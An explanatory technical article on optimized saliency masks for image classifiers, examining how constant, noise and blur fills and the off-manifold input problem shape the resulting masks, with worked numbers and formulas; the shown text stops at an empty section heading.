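# Blur, noise and constant fills in optimized saliency masks, and the problem of unnatural inputs

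## What a mask optimizer does and why hidden regions need a fill

An optimized saliency mask explains a single decision of an image classifier by marking the regions of the picture whose removal or retention most changes the classifier's output. It is a type of saliency method (also called an attribution method), which scores how important each pixel or region is to a prediction. Many saliency methods derive these scores from gradients inside the network, while mask optimization edits the picture and records how the output changes.

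Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced the basic form of the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Earlier researchers had covered parts of an image with a patch at fixed positions and measured how far the model's output fell each time. Fong and Vedaldi instead let an optimizer choose the region, so the search could account for the joint effect of hiding several areas.

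Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a lawn "robin", and someone wants to know which part of the photograph produced that label. The obvious test is to delete part of the picture and run the classifier again. The label should stay the same as long as the robin remains, and change once the robin is deleted.

### Scores, masks and the search

A classifier outputs one number for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest number. The class score is the number for the class under study, here robin. It can be a logit, which is the raw output of the network's last layer and has no fixed range, or a probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

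The choice of score affects what an optimizer can exploit. If a classifier with only two classes gives robin a logit of 5 and finch a logit of 2, the probability of robin is about 0.95. An edit to the picture that raises the finch logit to 5 lowers the probability of robin to 0.5 without changing the robin logit. Fong and Vedaldi minimized the softmax probability. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, used the logit, and Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability.

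The mask, m, is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it fully. The fill, r, is the content that replaces hidden pixels. A fixed rule called the perturbation operator combines the image, mask and fill into a single picture, the composite, and the classifier receives only this composite. The simplest operator multiplies each pixel by m and its fill by 1 − m, then adds the two. Blur often uses a different operator.

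Mask optimizers use fractional values, which partly hide a pixel, to make the search possible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 50,176 ways to keep some and replace the rest. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gives this combinatorial problem as the reason for optimizing a soft mask. With soft values, a small change in the mask makes a small change in the composite and hence in the score, so an optimizer can follow the gradient.

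The optimizer starts from an initial mask, builds the composite and runs the classifier on it to get the class score. Backpropagation, also used in ordinary training, then computes the slope of the score with respect to each mask value. The optimizer moves each value a small step in the direction that improves the objective, keeps it between 0 and 1, and repeats the process with the updated mask. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 iterations per image, and Trędowicz and colleagues ran 2,000.

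The fill affects each of those steps. The slope at a pixel depends on what would replace that pixel, so a different fill can change the direction of the mask's update even when the image and classifier stay the same.

### The two objectives

Fong and Vedaldi described two versions of the task. In the formulas below, x is the image, Φ(x, m) is the composite and f_c is the score for class c. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score:

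$$m^{*}=\arg\min_{m}\; f_c(\Phi(x,m))+\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$$

The second term, the size penalty, adds up 1 − m over all pixels, which is the amount of image replaced, and multiplies the sum by λ. Without it, the optimizer could replace the whole picture. If the score is a probability and λ is 0.0001, hiding 1,000 pixels adds a penalty of 0.1, so hiding them improves the total only if the probability of robin falls by more than 0.1.

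The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything else is replaced:

$$m^{*}=\arg\min_{m}\; -f_c(\Phi(x,m))+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here the penalty applies to what the mask keeps. Implementations usually add a smoothness penalty to either objective. This penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it discourages scattered specks and fine patterns.

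The deletion and preservation objectives can give different masks for the same picture, and both masks can be right, because deletion finds the regions necessary for the classification and preservation finds regions sufficient for it. If the photograph contains two robins, a deletion mask has to hide both before the score drops sharply, while a preservation mask can keep one and discard the other. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) combines the two in a single objective, which requires the class to be recognizable from the selected region and improbable once that region is removed.

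The important region is where m is close to 0 under the deletion objective and close to 1 under preservation, so comparing masks also requires checking which objective produced them. Fong and Vedaldi subtract their deletion masks from 1 before showing them beside other saliency maps, so that bright areas are the important ones in both.

The weight λ is a weak point in this formulation. Fong and colleagues object that the score, area and smoothness of a mask have no common unit, so masks made with different weights have no clear relation to each other. They instead fix the area in advance, find the best mask of that area, and repeat for several areas to find the smallest one that keeps the score above a chosen threshold.

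The preservation formula also rewards any increase in the score, even above the score of the untouched photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues avoid this by minimizing the squared difference between the model's output on the composite and its output on the original, which penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. All of these variations still require a fill.

### Why the classifier cannot receive a hole

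A hidden region of a photograph has to be filled with something, because a standard image classifier cannot process an image with pixels missing. Text is easier to handle, since deleting a word from a sentence just leaves a shorter sentence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and so need a complete grid of pixels. A filter multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the products, so it needs numbers in the hidden region too, and no number means "ignore this". Even zero represents a colour, either black or, if preprocessing has subtracted the average, some mid-tone.

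The problem also arises outside images. Most models compute their output from a full set of features, so anyone who wants to "remove" one has to choose a convention for doing it (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*). *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and someone enters 0 to see what it predicts without the blood-sugar reading. The input then represents a patient with a fatal blood-sugar level rather than one whose level hasn't been measured.

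Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut the image into patches and process the patches as a set, so Jain and colleagues can drop the patches they want to hide. But each patch is either kept or dropped, so dropping patches alone cannot represent an intermediate mask value such as 0.4.

For everything else, the practitioner chooses a fill. Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletion to resemble a naturalistic, or at least plausible, imaging effect. A leaf in front of the bird or a lens focused at the wrong distance would qualify. Since they had no access to the process that generates images, they used a constant colour, noise and blur as "obvious proxies". The table shows each fill applied to the same hidden strip of six neighbouring pixels, which runs from the robin's bright breast onto its darker wing. The brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are invented for illustration.

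| Content of the strip | Six neighbouring pixels | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181, 176, 184, 92, 88, 95 | breast, then a sharp edge, then wing |
| Constant grey | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | a flat patch |
| Noise | 203, 41, 127, 96, 238, 64 | television static |
| Blur | 146, 141, 137, 132, 128, 123 | a soft smear, lighter on the left |

Blur, noise and a constant grey all destroy the edge between breast and wing, which may be what the classifier relies on. The grey is fixed in advance, so it carries no information about the bird, but it adds a flat patch with its own border. Noise also carries no information about the bird, but it adds strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels that the bird never had. Blur creates the least conspicuous patch, but it computes the fill from the pixels it is supposed to hide, so the left end of the strip is still lighter than the right.

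Covert and colleagues count a feature as fully removed only if changing its original value would not affect the output. Fills of fixed grey or independent noise pass this test, but blur fails it.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) say in *Back to the Baseline* that a fill should remove the information in the region without pushing the picture too far from the kinds of input the model has learned to handle. Covert and colleagues' test covers only the removal of information. Applying the second requirement also requires defining those kinds of input.

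### A photograph with a grey rectangle in it

A classifier learns from a large collection of labelled pictures. The training distribution is, informally, the whole range of pictures that the same way of collecting would produce, together with how often each would appear. For a classifier of everyday photographs, this includes birds on lawns, birds on branches, and blurred or badly exposed pictures of birds. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) calls an input out-of-distribution when it does not come from the training distribution.

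Pasting a flat grey rectangle over the middle of a photograph of a robin creates an image that a camera is unlikely to produce. Every pixel has an ordinary colour, and grey rectangles are common in photographs, for example as filing cabinets or switched-off screens. The unusual part is the combination of a lawn, a tail and two feet with a perfectly even rectangle between them that has no lighting, texture or shadow.

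A photograph altered this way is an off-manifold input, meaning that the training distribution is very unlikely to produce anything like it. The manifold is the thin, curved sheet that natural photographs occupy in the space of all possible arrays of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. The altered photograph lies off this sheet.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the same thing with two features. If the second feature equals the first throughout the training data, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are normal. Replacing the second feature of (1, 1) with 0 gives (1, 0), a combination of familiar values that never occurs in the data.

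The network still returns a full set of class scores for an off-manifold input, because it has no other kind of output. Sarpong and Commey call this extrapolation, because training never corrected the model on such inputs and so the training data doesn't determine what it should output. The scores may still be sensible, since inputs can be off the manifold to different degrees, and a grey rectangle over a patch of distant grass may not change the scores. But good accuracy on real photographs doesn't guarantee sensible scores on altered ones.

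### Two readings of a finished mask

If the optimized mask picks out the robin's head and a strip of lawn beside it, one reading is that it marks the evidence the model uses on real images. The head would then matter whenever the model is given a picture of a robin, and the lawn probably would too, perhaps because many of the robins in the training pictures stood on grass. Most people read saliency masks this way. According to Hase and colleagues, people assume that an importance explanation reflects how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.

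The other reading is that the mask marks where this particular fill disturbs the model most. The mask may include the head because hiding it removed the beak and the eye, and the strip of lawn because a grey bar on green grass, next to a bird, raises the score of some other class. A part of the mask is an artifact if it changes the score by creating an unnatural pattern rather than by hiding evidence.

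Neither objective distinguishes between the two cases, because both formulas contain only a score and an area. A fall of 0.3 in the probability of robin counts the same whether it came from a missing beak or from a new edge. The optimizer also tries many composites and keeps whatever works, so if there is an easy way to mislead the classifier with the fill, the search has a good chance of finding it. Fong and Vedaldi raised this problem when they introduced the method. They wanted to describe the classifier under "normal operating conditions", and they warned that optimizing their own objective tends to produce inputs that the classifier would almost never receive in normal use.

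Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of an ibex. They search for a minimal set of pixels that the classifier still labels "ibex" when a masking value covers the rest, and they run the search with four different masking values. All four sets receive the label, but none overlaps the animal. Ibexes live among rocks, so the background could be real evidence, and the pixels' position alone does not show that the masking value influenced the label. But the masking value covers most of the picture, and the model may be responding to it as well as to the visible pixels.

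Researchers disagree about how to state the objection. Chang and colleagues say that fills such as blur and random colours make the method answer a different and somewhat unusual question, which is how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution. A common version of the objection is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was removed or because the image became unnatural. Hase and colleagues find this version too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, the cause is clear, because the features were replaced and the prediction changed. Their own objection is that the model's response to inputs that training never covered depends partly on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights, which are not what someone asking why the model answered "robin" wants to know about.

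A mask from a working optimizer shows how the model responds to the chosen fill, at least among the composites that the search visited. To conclude that it also shows what the model uses on real photographs, we need evidence from outside the optimization.

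## How a constant colour or noise enters the optimization

Constant colours and noise use the same perturbation operator, a weighted average of the photograph and the fill. At position u, the composite has the value

$$z(u)=m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,r(u)$$

where x(u) is the original pixel, r(u) is its fill and m(u) is its mask value. This averaging is blending. In a colour image it happens separately for red, green and blue, with the same mask value in all three. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, describe the constant-colour version as moving pixel intensities linearly towards a baseline, which is the usual word for a fill in work on attribution.

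A fractional mask value leaves a faint copy of the picture. In the six-pixel strip from the robin, the edge between breast and wing drops from 184 to 92. With a grey fill of 120 and a mask value of 0.1, it drops from about 126 to 117. The edge keeps a tenth of its contrast, and a classifier may still detect it. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 would hide the edge, because at the same mask value the noise still has a standard deviation of 45, while the difference across the edge is only about 9.

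### The slope at one pixel

A small change in m(u) changes only one pixel of the composite. If the fill does not depend on the mask, that pixel moves by x(u) − r(u) for each unit of m(u), and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m(u)}=\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z(u)}\,\bigl(x(u)-r(u)\bigr)$$

The fraction on the right is the classifier's gradient at that pixel of the composite, or how fast the class score rises as the pixel brightens. The term in brackets is the pixel's value minus the fill's value. In a colour image, the slope is the sum of these products over the three channels. Fong and Vedaldi derive the special case where the fill is zero and the mask keeps the whole image, which makes the slope the gradient times the pixel value.

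The formula holds for any constant colour or given noise sample. A fill such as the average colour of the pixels still visible would need an extra term, because that average depends on the mask.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. It differs from a mean-grey fill of 0.45 by 0.05, and from a black fill by 0.50. If the classifier's gradient were the same in both cases, the slope for this pixel would be ten times as large with the black fill.

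With a size penalty, that tenfold difference in slope can change the mask. Under the deletion objective, hiding a pixel lowers the loss only if its slope exceeds the penalty weight λ. With λ at 0.0001 and a classifier gradient of 0.001, the slope is 0.00005 against grey and 0.0005 against black, so the optimizer keeps the pixel in the grey run and starts to hide it in the black run. With a white fill, the difference becomes −0.50, so hiding the pixel raises the score and the optimizer keeps it.

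The classifier's gradient is the same for both fills only at the start, and only if the mask begins by keeping everything, because both composites are then the original photograph. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) starts with this all-ones mask, while Fong and Vedaldi start with a central disc already hidden. Once the mask has hidden something, the classifier receives different pictures in the two runs. At a mask value of 0.5, the example pixel is 0.475 in the grey run and 0.25 in the black run, and every other partly hidden pixel differs too. The gradient at one pixel depends on the whole picture, so the actual ratio of the two slopes can be far from ten, and the slopes can even have opposite signs.

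Only a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, has the same gradient in every composite, so the fill affects the mask's gradient only through the difference in brackets. Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for the deletion metric, which replaces pixels in order of their claimed importance and records how quickly the score falls. With a zero fill, the best order depends on each pixel's weight times its value. If uniform noise is added to each pixel, the best order depends on the weights alone. This is because the difference in brackets equals the pixel value for a zero fill, while for added noise its average is the same at every pixel. The fill therefore changes which pixels count as most important, even for a linear model.

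### Pixels that already have the fill's colour

If x(u) equals r(u), the difference is zero and so is the slope. The composite pixel is the same at every mask value, so the classifier gives the optimizer no information about how to set the mask there. Only the penalties affect that mask value. The deletion objective penalizes hiding pixels, so the pixel stays visible, and the preservation objective penalizes keeping them, so the pixel is replaced. In both cases the finished mask marks the pixel as unimportant.

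Painting a grey pixel grey changes nothing, but the classifier may still use that pixel. If the image shows a black cat on a pale sofa and the fill is black, an optimizer with the preservation objective can reproduce the cat's outline by keeping a rim of sofa, because the fill supplies the black body. The mask would then mark the sofa as the evidence, although the composite still shows a cat.

Penalties and coarse masks reduce the effect for isolated pixels. Fong and Vedaldi optimize a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, so each value controls a block of neighbouring pixels and its slope is a weighted sum over the block. A single pixel that matches the fill is therefore masked or kept along with its neighbours. Neither helps with a large area in the fill's colour, such as a grey rock or an overcast sky.

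Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee demonstrate this blindness in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* for integrated gradients, a related method that does not optimize a mask. With a black baseline, the method gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. Changing the baseline to another colour moves the blind spot to that colour. Integrated gradients computes the importance of a pixel as

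$$\phi(u)=\bigl(x(u)-r(u)\bigr)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z(u)}\,d\alpha,\qquad z=r+\alpha(x-r)$$

This sums the mask slope from above as every mask value rises together from 0 to 1 and the photograph fades in evenly from the fill. Both contain the factor x(u) − r(u), which is zero where a pixel matches the fill, so mask optimization is also blind to those pixels. The article's saliency maps do not carry over to mask optimization, because an optimizer changes the mask values unevenly and penalties also affect the result.

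Sturmfels and his co-authors note a defence of giving no importance to values that match the baseline, which is that a baseline is supposed to represent absence and a method should not give importance to what is absent. The defence fails in their blood-sugar example, where a patient's actual reading of 0 gets zero importance against a baseline of 0, although that reading would be fatal.

They also try a baseline that takes, for each pixel, the valid value farthest from the original. Each pixel then differs from its replacement by at least half the brightness range, so none is missed because it matches the fill. But dark pixels become white and bright ones black, so the fill is a crude negative of the photograph and still contains much of its information.

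### Choosing the colour

The dataset mean is one colour for all images. For ImageNet, the labelled photo collection used to train many of these classifiers, it is a warm grey (red 124, green 116, blue 104). *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its fills as a neutral colour that carries no information under the model's usual input scaling. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that covering parts of an image with this grey disturbed the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, less than black did.

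The image mean is the photograph's average colour. It is usually closer than a dataset-wide grey to the colours around the hidden region, but it puts information about the photograph's colours into that region. In a picture that is mostly lawn, the image mean is a dull green. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* warns that a green patch may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as giraffe.

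A fill of zero is black if it is applied before preprocessing and the dataset mean if it is applied afterwards. Preprocessing subtracts that mean and often also divides each channel by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.225, black becomes −2 and mean grey becomes 0. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask implicitly uses the dataset mean as the fill.

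Blending can happen before or after preprocessing. If the fill goes through the same conversion as the image, the result is the same either way, because the weights m and 1 − m add up to 1. The fill's red, green and blue values on the original 0 to 255 scale are enough to record it, but "zero" alone could mean black or grey.

None of these colours is reliably neutral for a trained network. Ideally, a picture containing only fill should give every class about the same score. But when Picard and colleagues gave such pictures to a ResNet classifier, it predicted particular classes with confidence for most of the fills.

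One response is to use several colours. Tokas and colleagues include both black and white, so that there is a contrasting fill for both dark and light objects. They hide a fixed region rather than optimizing a mask. They try each of seven fills and compare the image's embedding, a list of numbers that a separate vision-language model computes from it, before and after. For each image they keep the fill whose change to the embedding best matches the concept they want to hide. This avoids putting a grey fill on a grey object, but the scores of different images may then come from different fills.

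Brunke and colleagues found that the choice of fill matters in RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks. For one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing when it used one fill and the feet when it used another. RISE has no optimizer that could adapt to the fill, so the difference came from the fill alone.

### The edge around a flat patch

A constant fill also draws a line where the hidden region ends. If two neighbouring pixels have the same original value x and the same fill r, their difference in the composite is

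$$z(u)-z(v)=\bigl(m(u)-m(v)\bigr)\,(x-r)$$

Where the mask drops from 1 to 0, the full difference between the picture and the fill becomes an edge. Beside the robin's breast, which has a value of 181, a grey fill of 120 makes a step of 61 levels and a black fill makes a step of 181. The same difference gives the optimizer its slope, so no fill colour can give both a strong slope and a faint border at the same pixel.

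Convolutional networks contain many filters that respond to edges. When Balasubramanian and Feizi zeroed out the central square of a dog photograph at every layer of ResNet-50, the output of an early stage showed a bright line along the top of the square. They suspect that the abrupt step from image to zeros triggers the edge filters. They also show that the outline of a hidden region can reveal the class, as when the hole is shaped like a dog.

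A mask can create edges inside a region as well as at its border. If a patch of sky has brightness 0.80 and the grey fill is 0.45, a mask that alternates between 1 and 0.9 across the sky creates stripes with a contrast of 0.035, about 9 levels out of 255. An optimizer can arrange such values to draw nearly any faint pattern on any region that differs from the fill. Fong and Vedaldi say that constant and noise fills produce these artifacts more readily than blur does, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. The smoothness penalty discourages these artifacts.

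### Noise and its scale

A noise fill draws every r(u) at random, independently of its neighbours. Fong and Vedaldi use Gaussian noise. Picard and colleagues test Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uniform noise between 0 and 1.

The effect of these numbers depends on the scale of the input. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 resembles the values of a preprocessed image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the draws would fall outside the valid range, and clipping them would change the fill again. Tokas and colleagues centre their noise on 0, with a spread of 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, and clip it. Clipping sets all the negative draws to 0, so about half the values are black and the fill looks like dark speckle rather than grey static.

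*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) takes the mean and standard deviation of the noise from the image itself instead of using a fixed scale. The noise then has the photograph's overall brightness and contrast but none of its structure.

### One fixed sample or a fresh one at each step

An implementation can draw the noise once and reuse it, or redraw it at every step. With a fixed sample, x(u) − r(u) is random but stays the same throughout the run. The fill is brighter at some pixels and darker at others, and the optimizer can pick whichever pixels happen to help.

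Suppose 1,000 pixels each have a classifier gradient of magnitude 0.001 and a noise fill that is randomly 0.2 brighter or darker than the original. Hiding one pixel raises or lowers the score by 0.0002. Hiding all of them changes it by only about 0.006, because most of the changes cancel. But hiding only the 500 or so that lower the score reduces it by about 0.1. The resulting mask is speckled, and a different random draw would give a different pattern.

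A coarse mask weakens this selection. If one mask value controls a block of 64 pixels, their random contributions partly cancel, and the block's typical effect is about 8 times that of a single pixel instead of 64 times. Noise also causes the same blindness at scattered pixels. Sturmfels and his co-authors observe that, in integrated gradients, a single random baseline will by chance come close to some pixels' own values, and those pixels then get too little importance. They propose averaging over many draws.

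Fresh noise has the same benefit in mask optimization, since a speckle pattern that suits one draw has no advantage on the next. It also changes the slope. Measure brightness from the centre of the noise, so that r(u) has mean 0, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance τ². Write s for the class score as a function of this one composite pixel, s′ for its slope and s″ for its curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Averaging the mask slope over draws gives

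$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s'\,(x-r)\bigr]=x\,\mathbb{E}[s']-\mathbb{E}[r\,s']$$

The last average is generally not zero, because r is part of the composite at which s′ is evaluated. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, replaces the average of r times a function of r with the variance times the average derivative of that function. Here the function is s′(mx + (1 − m)r), and its derivative with respect to r is (1 − m)s″. So

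$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[s]=x\,\mathbb{E}[s']-\tau^{2}(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}[s'']$$

The term with s′ has the same form as the slope for a constant fill at the noise's central colour, except that it averages the classifier's gradient over noisy pictures. The curvature term, with s″, has no counterpart in the constant-fill slope. It results from averaging ordinary slopes over draws of the noise, and the optimizer never computes a second derivative.

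Curvature can give a pixel a nonzero slope even if the pixel already has the noise's central colour. Its x is 0, so the term with s′ vanishes. If the score falls whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, s″ is negative and the slope is positive, so hiding the pixel lowers the average score. With a variance of 0.04, a mask value of 0.5 and an average curvature of −0.5, the slope is 0.01.

However, the curvature term is zero at m = 1, so the starting mask matters. In a deletion run that starts by keeping everything, the score has no slope at such a pixel, and the size penalty holds the mask value at 1. In a preservation run, the penalty pushes the value below 1, where the curvature term is no longer zero.

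*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) takes the average over noise as the definition of the task. It looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the expected distortion low, meaning the average squared change in the output when noise replaces everything else. This splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_c(x)-f_c(z))^2\bigr]=\bigl(f_c(x)-\mathbb{E}[f_c(z)]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f_c(z)]$$

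A region can therefore matter either because noise there shifts the average score or because the score varies between noise samples. The 2021 follow-up estimates the expectation from 64 noise samples at each of 2,000 steps, so one mask takes 128,000 classifier evaluations, compared with 2,000 for a constant colour. Using a single new sample per step takes less computation but makes each slope estimate about eight times as variable.

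*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* also redraws the type of fill, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with Gaussian noise otherwise. The paper reports much better masks as a result, though it trains a network to produce masks for any image rather than optimizing one mask at a time. Redrawing prevents adaptation to one particular fill, but every composite with a noise fill still contains static, so an optimizer can still exploit the classifier's general response to static.

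All the fills in the table can leave the outline of the hidden region visible. The entries describe pixels with a mask value of 0.

| Fill | Removes | Leaves | Adds to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | colour and texture | areas that are already mean grey | a flat grey patch with moderate edges |
| Image mean | texture and local colour | the photograph's average colour | a flat tinted patch |
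| Black | colour and texture | areas that are already black | a flat dark patch with strong edges beside bright areas |
| Random colour, redrawn each step | colour and texture | matching areas, on occasional draws | a flat patch that changes colour |
| One fixed noise sample | colour and texture | scattered pixels that match by chance | static that the mask can shape into a pattern |
| Fresh noise each step | colour and texture | chance matches that average out | changing static, and a curvature term in the slope |

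## Choosing a blur and setting its radius

A blurred fill is computed from the photograph itself. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, where a neighbour at distance d has weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The blur radius σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian in pixels, so a larger σ averages over a wider area.

### What a given radius removes

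Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some fine and some coarse. The frequency f of a pattern is its number of cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1. Blur lowers the contrast of the stripes without moving them.

To find by how much, take stripes with brightness cos(2πfx). The blurred value at x is the average of cos(2πf(x + t)) over Gaussian offsets t. Expanding the cosine gives cos(2πfx) times cos(2πft), minus a sine term that cancels because offsets to the left and right have equal weight. The original stripes therefore return, multiplied by

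$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(2\pi f t)]=e^{-2\pi^{2}\sigma^{2}f^{2}}$$

This factor equals one half when the period is about 5.3 times σ. A pattern therefore keeps half its contrast at a period of about 53 pixels when σ = 10, and about 107 pixels when σ = 20. Finer patterns fade quickly. At σ = 10, stripes 10 pixels apart keep less than a millionth of their contrast, a loss large enough to erase feathers, an eye or the line of a beak.

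Blurring hardly changes coarse patterns. A pattern that spans a 224-pixel image once keeps 96% of its contrast at σ = 10 and 85% at σ = 20. The average colour has frequency zero, so it stays the same at every radius. A fully blurred photograph of a robin on a lawn is still green with a warm patch near the middle, and a classifier may have learned that such a patch on green is often a robin.

The blur also moves colour across the border of the hidden region. Tokas and colleagues blur the whole image at σ = 20 before pasting the result into the region, and note that pixels near the border pick up some content from just outside the region. If a mask hides an object's surroundings and keeps the object, the blurred surroundings contain a halo of the object's colour.

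Because blur leaves some colour and texture visible, Trędowicz and colleagues mix a second picture into the fill, a warped, flipped and recoloured copy of the photograph. Where the mask is near 0, the composite is a weighted average of this distorted copy and the blurred one. The distorted copy is meant to stop the optimizer from relying on the remaining colour correlations, while the blurred copy keeps the general layout of the scene.

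The effect of a blur radius given in pixels depends on the image size. Relative to image width, σ = 10 on a 224-pixel image is as strong as σ of about 23 on a 518-pixel one. Trędowicz and colleagues move from 224 to 518 pixels with the same hyperparameters, and if those include the blur radius, the blur is less than half as strong relative to the image. Shrinking an image after blurring it also shrinks the blur. If a 1,000-pixel photograph is blurred at σ = 10 and then shrunk to 224 pixels, the classifier receives an image with σ of only about 2.2 pixels.

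### Two operators with the same name

Some methods blur the photograph once and blend the original with the blurred copy in the proportion m to 1 − m. Others use variable-radius blur, in which the mask value at a pixel sets the width of the Gaussian there. Fong and colleagues write the second operator as

$$z(u)=\frac{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)\,x(v)}{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)},\qquad \sigma(u)=\sigma_{\max}\,(1-m(u))$$

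where g is the Gaussian weight from above and σ_max is the radius at a mask value of 0. The two operators agree when m is 0 or 1. In between they can differ enormously. The table gives the contrast that remains with a maximum radius of 10, for an area in which the mask is uniform.

| Mask value | Period 10, blending | Period 10, variable radius | Period 50, blending | Period 50, variable radius |
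|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.7% | 73% | 82% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 45% |

When the mask blends the picture with a blurred copy, a half-transparent value leaves a faint but sharp version of the picture, as it does with a constant colour. When the mask sets the blur radius instead, the same value removes nearly all the fine detail and keeps most of the coarse detail. The mask value then works like a cut-off for the size of detail rather than a degree of visibility.

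Under the size penalty, a deletion mask value of 0.7 adds only 0.3 per pixel, yet with variable-radius blur it removes 83% of the contrast at a period of 10 pixels. An optimizer can therefore strip the texture from a large area for less than a third of the penalty for hiding it fully. If the mask is then thresholded at 0.5, that whole area counts as kept. Fong and colleagues reduce the problem by penalizing any difference between the sorted mask values and a list of exact zeros and ones, which leaves few intermediate values.

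The formula for variable-radius blur in Fong and Vedaldi's original 2017 paper is inverted. It gives the width of the Gaussian as σ₀ times m(u), which blurs a pixel most where m is 1. The constant and noise fills in the same equation keep the pixel where m is 1, and the size penalty also treats 1 as keeping it. The 2019 formula, which uses 1 − m(u), is consistent with them. If code follows the 2017 formula, the error is recognizable because the masks come out uniform. Under the deletion objective, the whole mask goes to 1, because that blurs the entire picture at no penalty, and under the preservation objective it goes to 0, which leaves the entire picture sharp at no penalty.

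### The pyramid and its defaults

Computing variable-radius blur directly takes a lot of computation because each pixel needs its own Gaussian at every step of the optimization. At σ = 20, a Gaussian cut off at four standard deviations covers 161 by 161 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image would need about 1.3 billion multiplications per colour channel. Fong and colleagues avoid this by computing a pyramid once, which is a stack of copies of the image blurred at evenly spaced radii from 0 to σ_max. At each step, the mask value at a pixel sets the blur radius there, and the composite takes a weighted average of that pixel in the two copies with the nearest radii.

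The paper gives no value for σ_max, but TorchRay, the library released with it, does. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* sets a default maximum radius of 20 pixels and 8 copies, so the radii are about 2.9 pixels apart. The function that most users call, extremal_perturbation, has no argument for the maximum radius and always uses 20. Its sigma argument, which defaults to 21, sets the smoothness of the mask, so lowering it to 10 gives the mask finer detail but does not weaken the blur.

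When a mask value falls between two copies in the pyramid, the result is a blend of those copies. With the default settings, a mask value of 0.93 lies halfway between the sharp image and the copy with a radius of 2.9. At that value, stripes with a period of 4 pixels keep about 50% of their contrast, whereas exact variable-radius blur would leave about 8%. Adding more copies would bring the pyramid closer to exact blur but use more memory.

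The interpolation also has a useful side effect. Differentiating the exact operator with respect to the mask value gives

$$\frac{\partial z(u)}{\partial m(u)}=-\sigma_{\max}^{2}\,(1-m(u))\,\nabla^{2}(g_{\sigma(u)}*x)(u)$$

The last factor is the Laplacian of the blurred image, which measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its immediate neighbours. The formula treats the image as continuous and relies on Gaussian blur spreading brightness the way heat spreads through a plate. The factor 1 − m(u) makes the slope zero at a mask value of 1, so the class score gives no direction to a run that starts with everything visible. In the pyramid, the slope just below 1 is seven times the difference between the sharp image and its first blurred copy. The constraint on the mask's area pushes values below 1 from the first step.

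### Smooth regions get almost no score

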